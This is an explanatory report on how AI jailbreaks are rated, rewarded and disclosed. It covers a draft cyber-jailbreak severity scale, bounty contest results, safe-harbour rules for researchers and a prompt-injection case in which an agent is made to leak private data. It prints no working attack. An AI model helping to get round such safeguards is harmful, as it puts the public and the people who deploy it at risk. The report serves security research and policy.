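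The settlement gave the government a larger role in future releases. Anthropic promised to give designated agencies more early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to tell them promptly about significant jailbreaks. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the outcome but wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking", according to CyberScoop.

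A similar problem arose almost immediately with another company's model. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security policy, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, just as Washington was lifting its limits on access to that model. The newsletter says the same pattern forced Fable 5 offline. But a universal jailbreak is much more serious than what Amazon reported, at least on Anthropic's account, and restrictions on GPT-5.6 Sol were being loosened at the time.

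### How the draft scale works

By 4 July Anthropic had published an early draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) described the scale as a way for companies and governments to discuss risk. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were among the partners helping to develop it. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

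People rate a jailbreak on four axes and add the scores to get an initial level.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Help beyond the tools an attacker already has | Widely available tools can do the same | The model gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many tasks or targets the technique works on | It works on a single flaw | It works on many kinds of target or attack |
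| Ease of weaponisation | The effort needed to turn a known technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | A trusted reporter keeps it confidential, or finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public or very easy to find |

A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 without further scoring, however easy or widely known it is. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They can raise it if, for example, the jailbreak exposes a new critical flaw in widely used software, the company can't stop it soon, or it becomes more dangerous when combined with other known weaknesses.

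Adding the scores makes sense if each point represents a several-fold increase in risk, as the levels do. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities:

log(*a* × *b*) = log *a* + log *b*

A jailbreak that is ten times as useful and works on ten times as many targets would then be about 100 times as serious. A logarithmic scale cannot represent zero gain, so the special rule covers that case. Anthropic calls the scale logarithmic only "in spirit", so this reasoning is a rationale for the arithmetic, not a measured relationship.

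The first axis concerns skill in hacking, and the third, skill in using language models. A jailbreak that gives experts valuable help may still take a lot of patient prompting to reproduce. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to work out which answers are right is supplying the expertise the model was supposed to provide.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a real flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used logging software. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to identify the flaw.

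Suppose this happened in December 2021, when no other tool or model could find Log4Shell. The capability gain would be high, since the attacker would learn a way into a huge number of systems that nobody was yet defending. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. Assessors could still raise the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software.

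If somebody jailbroke a present-day model and got the same answer, the rating would be CJS-0. The model's behaviour would be the same as in the earlier case, but every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain would be zero. The rating would stay the same even if the jailbreak worked first time and thousands of people had copied it.

Amazon's finding would probably be rated CJS-0 too, if Anthropic was right that weaker models could do everything in the report. The jailbreak that led to the worldwide withdrawal would then fall into the lowest category. That rating may be correct, but it depends on the same comparison with weaker models that Anthropic used to defend itself.

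### Problems with the scale

Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people rate jailbreaks of its models. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, and a co-author complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies evaluate outsiders' reports by opaque internal methods and have an incentive to play down how severe the jailbreaks are. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many leading developers before release, finds that they contest its severity ratings. A public scale would at least let someone reporting a jailbreak see which of the four scores was in dispute.

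The ban on lowering a level stops a company from reducing the final rating, but a company that wanted a low rating could still start with a low score for capability gain, and a zero would end the process. The most important safeguard would therefore be an independent check on that first score. The drafting partners cannot fully provide one, since Microsoft and Google also sell AI models and would be subject to the same standard.

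To test how much room the scale leaves for judgement, several teams, some with no connection to the developers, could rate the same set of jailbreaks without seeing one another's scores. If they usually agreed to within one level, the scale would be useful even though a company drafted it. Automated judges of jailbroken answers have disagreed widely, so people scoring these four axes may not agree either.

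Another difficulty is that the baseline moves. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish by itself. The company restricted access so defenders could use it first, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Five months later Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also had strong abilities of this kind.

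A jailbreak that unlocked such abilities in Fable 5 might have scored very high for capability gain in June and much lower in October. The drop is reasonable for a company deciding which flaw to fix first, since an attacker with GLM-5.3 has less need to jailbreak Fable 5. But it could easily mislead the public, because attackers as a whole would have become more capable. Any published rating should include its date and the tools used for comparison.

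The draft also does not specify whether a jailbroken rival counts as an existing tool. This matters because Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the two models FAR.AI jailbroke cheaply in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If assessors include those models in the baseline, one company's poor safeguards will lower the severity rating of another company's failures. If assessors leave those models out, the scores will exaggerate what an attacker gains.

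The same principle applies to what Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. Anthropic wants its classifiers to block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, but generally allow searches those models can already do. As competitors improve, it should therefore let Fable 5 do more. That would address part of Moussouris's complaint, but only if Anthropic loosens the classifiers as readily as it tightened them in June.

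The discoverability score may also encourage people to publish jailbreaks instead of reporting them privately. A confidential report from someone the company trusts scores zero on this axis, whereas a public post gets the maximum score. This fairly reflects the immediate danger, but a researcher whose private report gets a low priority could raise its rating by publishing it. Companies could avoid rewarding that by setting deadlines for private reports based on how severe the jailbreak would be if it leaked.

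The scale covers only cyber risk, so it could not have rated most of what Pliny claimed in June, including the claims about chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Anthropic also excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt, because it publishes those prompts. Extending the scale to biology would require a different baseline, since an attacker can run a vulnerability scanner in minutes but has no comparable way to check instructions for a biological weapon.

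### Rival and later ratings

0DIN, which pays bounties for flaws in AI models, already has a rating system that covers other subjects. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a severity score from 0 to 10 and separate automated tests for specific kinds of forbidden content, including biological weapons. An answer must score at least 70% on such a test to qualify for a bounty submission. Some of these tests check for indicators of dangerous content, which makes them quick and consistent. But an answer can contain all the indicators and still be wrong, so a high score on them is not good evidence of uplift.

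In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose founders include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scoring system for ordinary software flaws. The Forum's system rates jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The proposal suggests that the approach has support beyond Anthropic, though the companies whose models it would rate still have a large part in writing it.

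Security teams have used CVSS for two decades to decide which software flaws to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need a similar scale because developers will never eliminate them entirely. This is a good reason to have one, but jailbreak ratings will need retesting more often than CVSS scores do. A software flaw usually stays the same until somebody changes the code, while a jailbreak may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and a company can change the classifiers around its model overnight.

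### The jailbreak that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided not to release it. In June Pliny had posted screenshots, which Anthropic could examine and dispute. Withholding the new method kept it away from people who might misuse it, but also prevented outsiders from judging whether it was universal.

Five days later, FAR.AI reported that its attacks had failed to break Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This does not refute Pliny's claim, because others could succeed where FAR.AI failed. The UK's AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in Sol earlier that month. OpenAI may have fixed them before FAR.AI's tests, or FAR.AI may have tried different methods.

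Pliny's decision shows that a jailbreaker with a large public reputation may choose not to publish. Showing that jailbreakers share a norm against releasing universal attacks would take many similar decisions, and probably some criticism of people who published anyway. Researchers would struggle to count those decisions, since most people who keep a jailbreak to themselves have no reason to announce it. Those who do announce it can still gain attention without publishing the attack.

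Keeping a jailbreak secret leaves it unfixed unless the company learns how it works. Secrecy would lower its discoverability score on the CJS scale, but a jailbreak that enabled many kinds of expert-level attack could still score highly on the other axes.

Another researcher took a more public approach that same month, describing several ways around the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots with collaborators from CERT, the security coordination group at the Software Engineering Institute. On 5 December iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported the researcher's complaint that one jailbreak still worked and that Anthropic was not answering emails about it. This is one person's account and does not establish how severe the jailbreak is. If it is accurate, public disclosure and the involvement of an established security organisation were not enough to get the jailbreak fixed within five months.

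## Bug bounties, legal protection and reporting channels

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws under set terms. Anthropic began offering bounties for jailbreaks in 2024, and OpenAI was doing so by 2025. Participants get permission to attack the model, a place to report the result and a chance of payment. In return, they usually accept the company's decision on whether the attack counts, and often promise to keep the attack secret. The legal position of people who test models without joining a programme depends on the company's general rules and on two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

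### What jailbreak bounties have found

The best-documented results come from two tests of early safeguard classifiers, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). In the first, the company invited independent jailbreakers to attack a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, offering up to $15,000 for a single technique that drew detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and none succeeded. However, the prototype was expensive to run and refused too many harmless questions, so part of its resistance came from a strictness that customers would not have accepted.

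Anthropic reduced these problems and opened a public demo of the new version on 3 February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The demo drew 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic ruled that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline because the participant had to change the jailbreak substantially for some questions and supply part of the answer to the last one.

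The company had advertised $30,000 in prizes but paid $55,000 so that all four received something. The total came to about $15 per hour of testing, and the other participants earned nothing.

The demo was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but on a live product it could have updated them and investigated accounts that kept triggering them. Mistakes by the grader probably did not affect the outcome. Anthropic found that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of verdicts, and it regraded the work of the two people who got stuck on the last question.

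Less is public about the later bounties. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered invited testers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated, unreleased system. In its notice, the company says that the programme ended and that participants moved to a new one for Claude Opus 4, but it gives no results. Before Fable 5 came out in June 2026, an external bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek.

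OpenAI's jailbreak bounties focus on biology. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to ten biology and chemistry questions without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answers using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the list to five questions and kept only the $25,000 prize. OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent in July 2026 and doubled the prize to $50,000. The announcement did not include results from earlier rounds.

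The two companies also define success differently. Anthropic's demo seems to have allowed small changes in wording between questions, while OpenAI's main prize requires one prompt that works on every question. A jailbreak that won Anthropic's bounty might therefore not qualify for OpenAI's.

0DIN, an independent bounty programme, collects jailbreaks from outside researchers and tries all of them on each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of them worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5 on its first day. The drop suggests that Anthropic is closing known holes, though testing old attacks doesn't measure how many new ones people will find. 0DIN sells a scanner for such tests, so it has an interest in showing that every model has weaknesses.

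The figure for Fable 5 is less certain than the other two. Testing stopped when Anthropic withdrew the model. Hall does not say how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains, or whether any answers came from Opus 4.8, which handles sensitive requests for Fable 5. Even if all 11 jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 itself, they would not contradict the bounty's empty result, because 0DIN also counts jailbreaks that are not universal.

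### What an empty bounty can prove

To see how much 1,000 hours without a find can prove, suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks independently and at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in *T* hours is then:

P(0) = e^(−λ*T*)

By the usual 95% standard, the test rules out any rate that would have given an empty result less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λ*T*) equal to 0.05 gives λ*T* ≈ 3. With *T* = 1,000 hours, the highest rate compatible with the result is about 0.003 per hour, or one find per 333 hours. The same calculation gives a limit of about one find per 1,000 hours for the 3,000-hour prototype test.

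The Fable 5 result is weaker evidence than it may sound. Participants in the 2025 demo found one universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours. If Fable 5 were exactly that hard to break, a 1,000-hour test would still find no universal jailbreak 76% of the time, so finding none does not by itself show that Fable 5 was better defended than the demo. The public could also match the testers' 1,000 hours on launch day if 500 people each spent two hours trying to jailbreak a new model.

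The demo also gives good reason to doubt that finds come at a constant rate. All four full successes came in the last two of the seven days. If each had been equally likely to fall on any day, the chance of this would be (2/7)^4, or less than 1%. Participants probably learned what the classifiers blocked and built on their earlier attempts. Anthropic also announced the cash prizes only on the third day, which may have attracted more determined people. Either way, testers may be close to a jailbreak when a bounty ends, and the formula does not account for this.

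How much evidence an hour of testing provides also depends on the tester's skill and tools. A few skilled people achieve most of the successes in contests, so 1,000 hours from people like them would be much better evidence than 1,000 hours from beginners. A tester who uses an automated attacker can make far more attempts in an hour than a person typing by hand.

A jailbreak is also counted only if the finder reports it and the company accepts it as universal. Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak in July 2026 but did not publish it, and a criminal would have even less reason to report one. With so few finds, a company's ruling on one borderline case can change the result considerably. The demo's total would have been two if Anthropic had accepted the borderline jailbreak.

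When testers find no universal jailbreak, companies could make that result more informative by publishing how close the testers came. A model that answered nine of ten forbidden questions would be far more worrying than one that answered two, but both would count as having no universal jailbreak. Anthropic published how many people cleared each question in its 2025 demo.

A company can also search its own usage records for successful attacks. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that after Pliny's claim in June 2026, Anthropic reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce genuinely dangerous content. Such a review can cover far more activity than any bounty, but it might miss a jailbreak disguised well enough to fool the classifiers.

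### Jailbreaks and ordinary software flaws

AI companies run separate bounties for ordinary software flaws, such as a fault that lets someone into another user's account. OpenAI's first bounty, opened in 2023, excluded model misbehaviour because such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. Anthropic's public software bounty also excludes jailbreaks. Under its May 2026 policy, the company asks people to report jailbreaks by email instead.

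OpenAI's argument has some force. A developer who trains a model to resist one jailbreak may find that a reworded version still works, whereas a programmer can often fix a faulty line of code and confirm that the fix works. But a bounty can measure how hard a system is to break, which is useful even if the company can't fix everything testers find. OpenAI's later biology bounties suggest that it came to accept this, at least for the most dangerous subjects.

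In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for problems that fall between these two kinds. It covers harm done through AI agents, such as when an attacker uses prompt injection to make someone's agent leak private data. It still excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI leaves to its private programmes. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

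A prompt injection must work at least 50% of the time to qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty. This saves OpenAI's staff from investigating flukes, but it excludes less reliable attacks that a criminal could still use by sending them to many people.

Bounties for software flaws are much larger. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports base rewards of up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products and $100,000 for exceptional ones. These bounties also have a clearer record. OpenAI paid for 409 vulnerabilities between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*.

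| Programme | Who may enter | What it pays | What must stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, universal jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 for each new one | The jailbreak, even after a fix, as well as the test questions and details of the safeguards |
| OpenAI, universal biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000, with smaller sums for partial success | All prompts, answers, findings and communications, under the GPT-5.5 terms |
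| OpenAI, safety and abuse problems | The public | Up to $7,500 | The launch announcement sets no secrecy terms |
| 0DIN, jailbreaks and other AI flaws | Outside researchers | Depends on severity and impact | Finders must disclose responsibly |
| Anthropic, software flaws | The public, except people under US sanctions or living in sanctioned countries | A reward for the first reproducible report | The flaw, until Anthropic gives written confirmation |
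| OpenAI, software flaws | Independent researchers | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | OpenAI publishes confirmed flaws and credits finders who ask |

### Secrecy and the public's interest in results

Bounties for software flaws allow more disclosure than bounties for jailbreaks. In its software policy, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish their findings and asks only to coordinate the timing. OpenAI gives confirmed software flaws public identifiers and links them to advisories. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a confidentiality agreement and forbids participants to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without permission. They may say only that the programme exists and that they take part.

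There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A jailbreak that the company has fixed may work again after slight rewording, so publishing it could help somebody find another. Testers also see test questions about biological weapons, which the company can't reuse if people have prepared for them. The programme sometimes covers classifiers that Anthropic has not yet launched, and discussing those publicly would give attackers a head start.

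But Anthropic decides at its own discretion whether a jailbreak qualifies for a bounty, and the agreements prevent a tester who disagrees from explaining why in public. When the company announces that nobody found a universal jailbreak, readers therefore have to trust the company. Only Anthropic may publish the data that participants submit.

Anthropic's February 2025 demo shows that a company can report useful results without releasing the attacks. The company published the number of participants, hours spent, payments, broad types of technique that worked and winners' names. Companies could publish the same information for every bounty and let participants dispute it, which would give the public most of what it needs at little risk.

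Disclosing individual jailbreaks requires more caution. Software researchers usually keep a flaw confidential for an agreed period, often 90 days, and a similar limit would suit most jailbreaks once the company has fixed them. A universal jailbreak that still gets a model to help with biological weapons should stay secret for longer, but someone outside the company should know it exists.

### What company rules allow

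Outsiders who test models without joining a bounty have much less protection. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues published an audit of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They found that none offered comprehensive protection, after checking whether each had a bug bounty, a research access programme or a safe harbour, and whether it explained account suspensions and allowed appeals.

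Some of these companies promised not to sue people who reported flaws, but the promises mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, so their promises give little reassurance to somebody whose findings may embarrass them.

The team also knew of accounts suspended for public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, and found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who showed that its image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Suspended users can quickly lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and opening another account is difficult if the company has blocked their credit card and email address.

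Researchers adapted to these risks in ways that probably made their work less useful. Many worked on Meta's downloadable Llama models, because nobody could close their account. Some may have chosen milder attacks than the ones that worried them most. This evidence comes from informal discussions among the team and its colleagues, so it can't show how common the problem was. It also leaves out anyone too worried to start such research.

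Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbour. A company offering a legal safe harbour promises not to sue people who follow its published rules, and agrees that their tests count as authorised access. A company offering a technical safe harbour promises not to suspend those people's accounts. Researchers need both, because a promise not to sue does little to help someone who loses access halfway through a study.

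Criminals could pretend to be researchers, so the proposal makes protection depend on what a person did, such as whether they reported the flaw promptly and left other people's data alone. A court can examine this afterwards, but a company has to decide whether to suspend an account while the activity is still happening. The team therefore suggested that universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, or that independent reviewers could hear appeals. Appeals would be fairer to hobbyists, who may have no institution to vouch for them.

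A company can promise not to sue testers, but it can't stop a prosecutor from charging them. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, allows lawsuits against people who use a computer without authorisation, and some violations are crimes. In 2022 the Justice Department adopted a policy of not charging good-faith security research, but its definition covers security flaws and does not clearly extend to biased or harmful answers. Producing certain images is illegal in some places even for testers, and no AI company can give permission for it.

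Some companies have since improved their rules. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the audit, although hobbyists can't be sure that "academic" includes them. A year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. But it relied on the original audit, so it is weak evidence of what had changed by then.

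The jailbreak bounties are a more substantial change, since companies now pay some outsiders to do what their terms otherwise prohibit. The general rules have changed less. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) excludes adversarial testing of models, and the company's May 2026 software policy still reserves "final and sole discretion" over who has acted in good faith. Anthropic invites people to email jailbreaks in both documents, but its promise not to sue covers research that follows the policy, and jailbreaks are outside the policy's scope. Anyone who reports one therefore seems to depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

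Further voluntary change may be slow. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that several companies said they would not change their practices until the government made them. It calls on Congress to add a safe harbour for AI research to a proposed law on access to social media data. It also proposes that the Defense Department's bug bounty for AI models, which covered only security flaws, pay for reports of unsafe behaviour.

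### The request for a copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American copyright law, creates a further risk. It generally prohibits people from getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, according to National Law Review, and a company might argue that its safeguards are such a measure. The Copyright Office considers temporary exemptions every three years, and in the round that ended in 2024 it received a request for one covering research on the trustworthiness of AI systems.

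The requested DMCA exemption would have covered research on biased, sexually explicit or copyright-infringing output, according to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*. Klyman and colleagues supported the request and report that the Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner did too.

In the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), Shira Perlmutter, then head of the office, recommended against the proposed exemption, and the final rule left it out. She accepted that the trustworthiness of AI mattered but found that the harm researchers described came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201. She suggested that legislators or another agency might be better placed to act. Law360 notes that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had taken a different view.

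The refusal did not make AI research illegal. Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office said the refusal was not a comment on the policy behind the research, which was "not within the scope of 1201", according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that copyright law is not the main obstacle. But the Office did not rule that jailbreaking is lawful, so researchers still can't be certain that it is.

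A copyright exemption would have solved only part of the problem. Klyman and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could still face claims under the hacking law, and companies could still close their accounts. Supporters can try again in the next round, due in 2027, but Congress or the companies could give researchers much broader protection.

### HackerOne's safe harbour

In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organisations, published a standard safe harbour for AI research to make voluntary protection easier to adopt (HackerOne, 2026). Its customers can add the safe harbour to their programmes. An organisation that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised and not to take legal action. The organisation also grants limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports the researcher if someone else brings a claim over the authorised work.

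Standard wording should especially help hobbyists, because few of them can pay a lawyer to interpret each company's policy. But the protection covers only systems that the organisation using the wording owns or controls. If a bank used it for a chatbot built on another company's model, a tester would have the bank's permission but not necessarily the model maker's.

The safe harbour's effect depends on who adopts it, and the announcement named no adopters. The same press release lists Anthropic as a HackerOne customer, but that doesn't mean Anthropic has adopted the safe harbour. In HackerOne's record of Anthropic's May 2026 software policy, the field for AI safe-harbour protection is blank. This doesn't prove that Anthropic had declined the protection, but a researcher could hardly rely on having it. The scheme would be much more useful if HackerOne published a list of adopters.

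### Flaws that affect many models

Bounties and safe harbours mostly connect one researcher with one company, but many attacks work on several companies' models. Anthropic's disclosure policy asks people who find a shared flaw to report it to each company separately. This is a lot of work for a hobbyist, who may have to describe the same attack in a different format each time. The companies may also finish their fixes at different times, and one that publishes early could expose the others.

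In 2025 Longpre and a wider group of researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which calls for shared flaw reports and a body to coordinate the response to flaws that affect many models. HackerOne supports the paper. Cohen and Sherrets argue in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure* that existing methods for managing software vulnerabilities could also work for AI flaws. HackerOne sells services of this kind, so it would probably gain if AI companies adopted them.

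A shared report would be most useful if it recorded the details people usually leave out when they announce a jailbreak: the model's version, the date, the number of attempts and successes, and which other models they tried. It should also include a severity score once companies accept a common scale.

A coordinating body could pass such a report to every affected company and set one date for disclosure. It could also notice when several people have found versions of the same flaw. However, its large collection of working attacks would be an attractive target for thieves. Companies might also hesitate to share details of how their safeguards failed with a body that includes their competitors. An organisation that does not sell AI models would be better suited to the role, and it would need to limit how long it keeps full prompts.

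The United States has begun to build something similar for cybersecurity. An executive order of June 2026 set up a government clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has promised to take part. If the clearinghouse handles only cybersecurity, it will not help someone whose jailbreak produces biological instructions or encourages self-harm. In 2024, Klyman and colleagues proposed a broader "help-line" for AI flaws. Even a simple version, with one address and staff who know whom to contact, would help people who have no connections at the companies.

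### Routes open to an unaffiliated amateur

A public contest such as Gray Swan's is probably the easiest way for an amateur to start, since the organiser gives permission in advance and entrants don't need institutional backing. 0DIN is an option for people who prefer to choose their own targets, and OpenAI's public safety bounty suits those who can reliably hijack an agent.

The private jailbreak bounties pay more but are harder to enter. OpenAI asks applicants for their name, affiliation and experience, and invites people from a list of testers it already trusts. In 2025 Anthropic asked for experienced red teamers or people with demonstrated expertise in finding jailbreaks. A hobbyist with no affiliation could point to a good contest record, so the record may be worth more than the contest's prize money.

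Security researchers have also been able to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 to Anthropic through HackerOne since the model's return, though the announcement mentions no payment. Since May 2025, Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that other people have posted on social media or forums.

Software bounties offer the largest rewards and often accept anyone, but they require more technical skill, and AI has made them more crowded. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic may close AI-written reports that describe false or purely theoretical flaws, and requires a working demonstration with every submission. Safeguards may also block amateurs who want help from a leading model. Anthropic lists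 bug bounties as a high-risk activity and expects Fable 5 to block requests related to them until it has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate.

Amateurs can avoid the risk of account suspension by testing an open-weight model on their own computer, if its licence allows it. They can repeat the test as often as they like, and others can check the results on the same version of the model.

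An amateur who gets a commercial model to help with fraud or encourage self-harm has fewer options. The standing jailbreak bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI concentrate on biology. OpenAI's public bounty excludes jailbreaks, although it may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear fix. The amateur can otherwise submit the jailbreak to 0DIN, if it meets 0DIN's standards, or email the company with no promise of payment.
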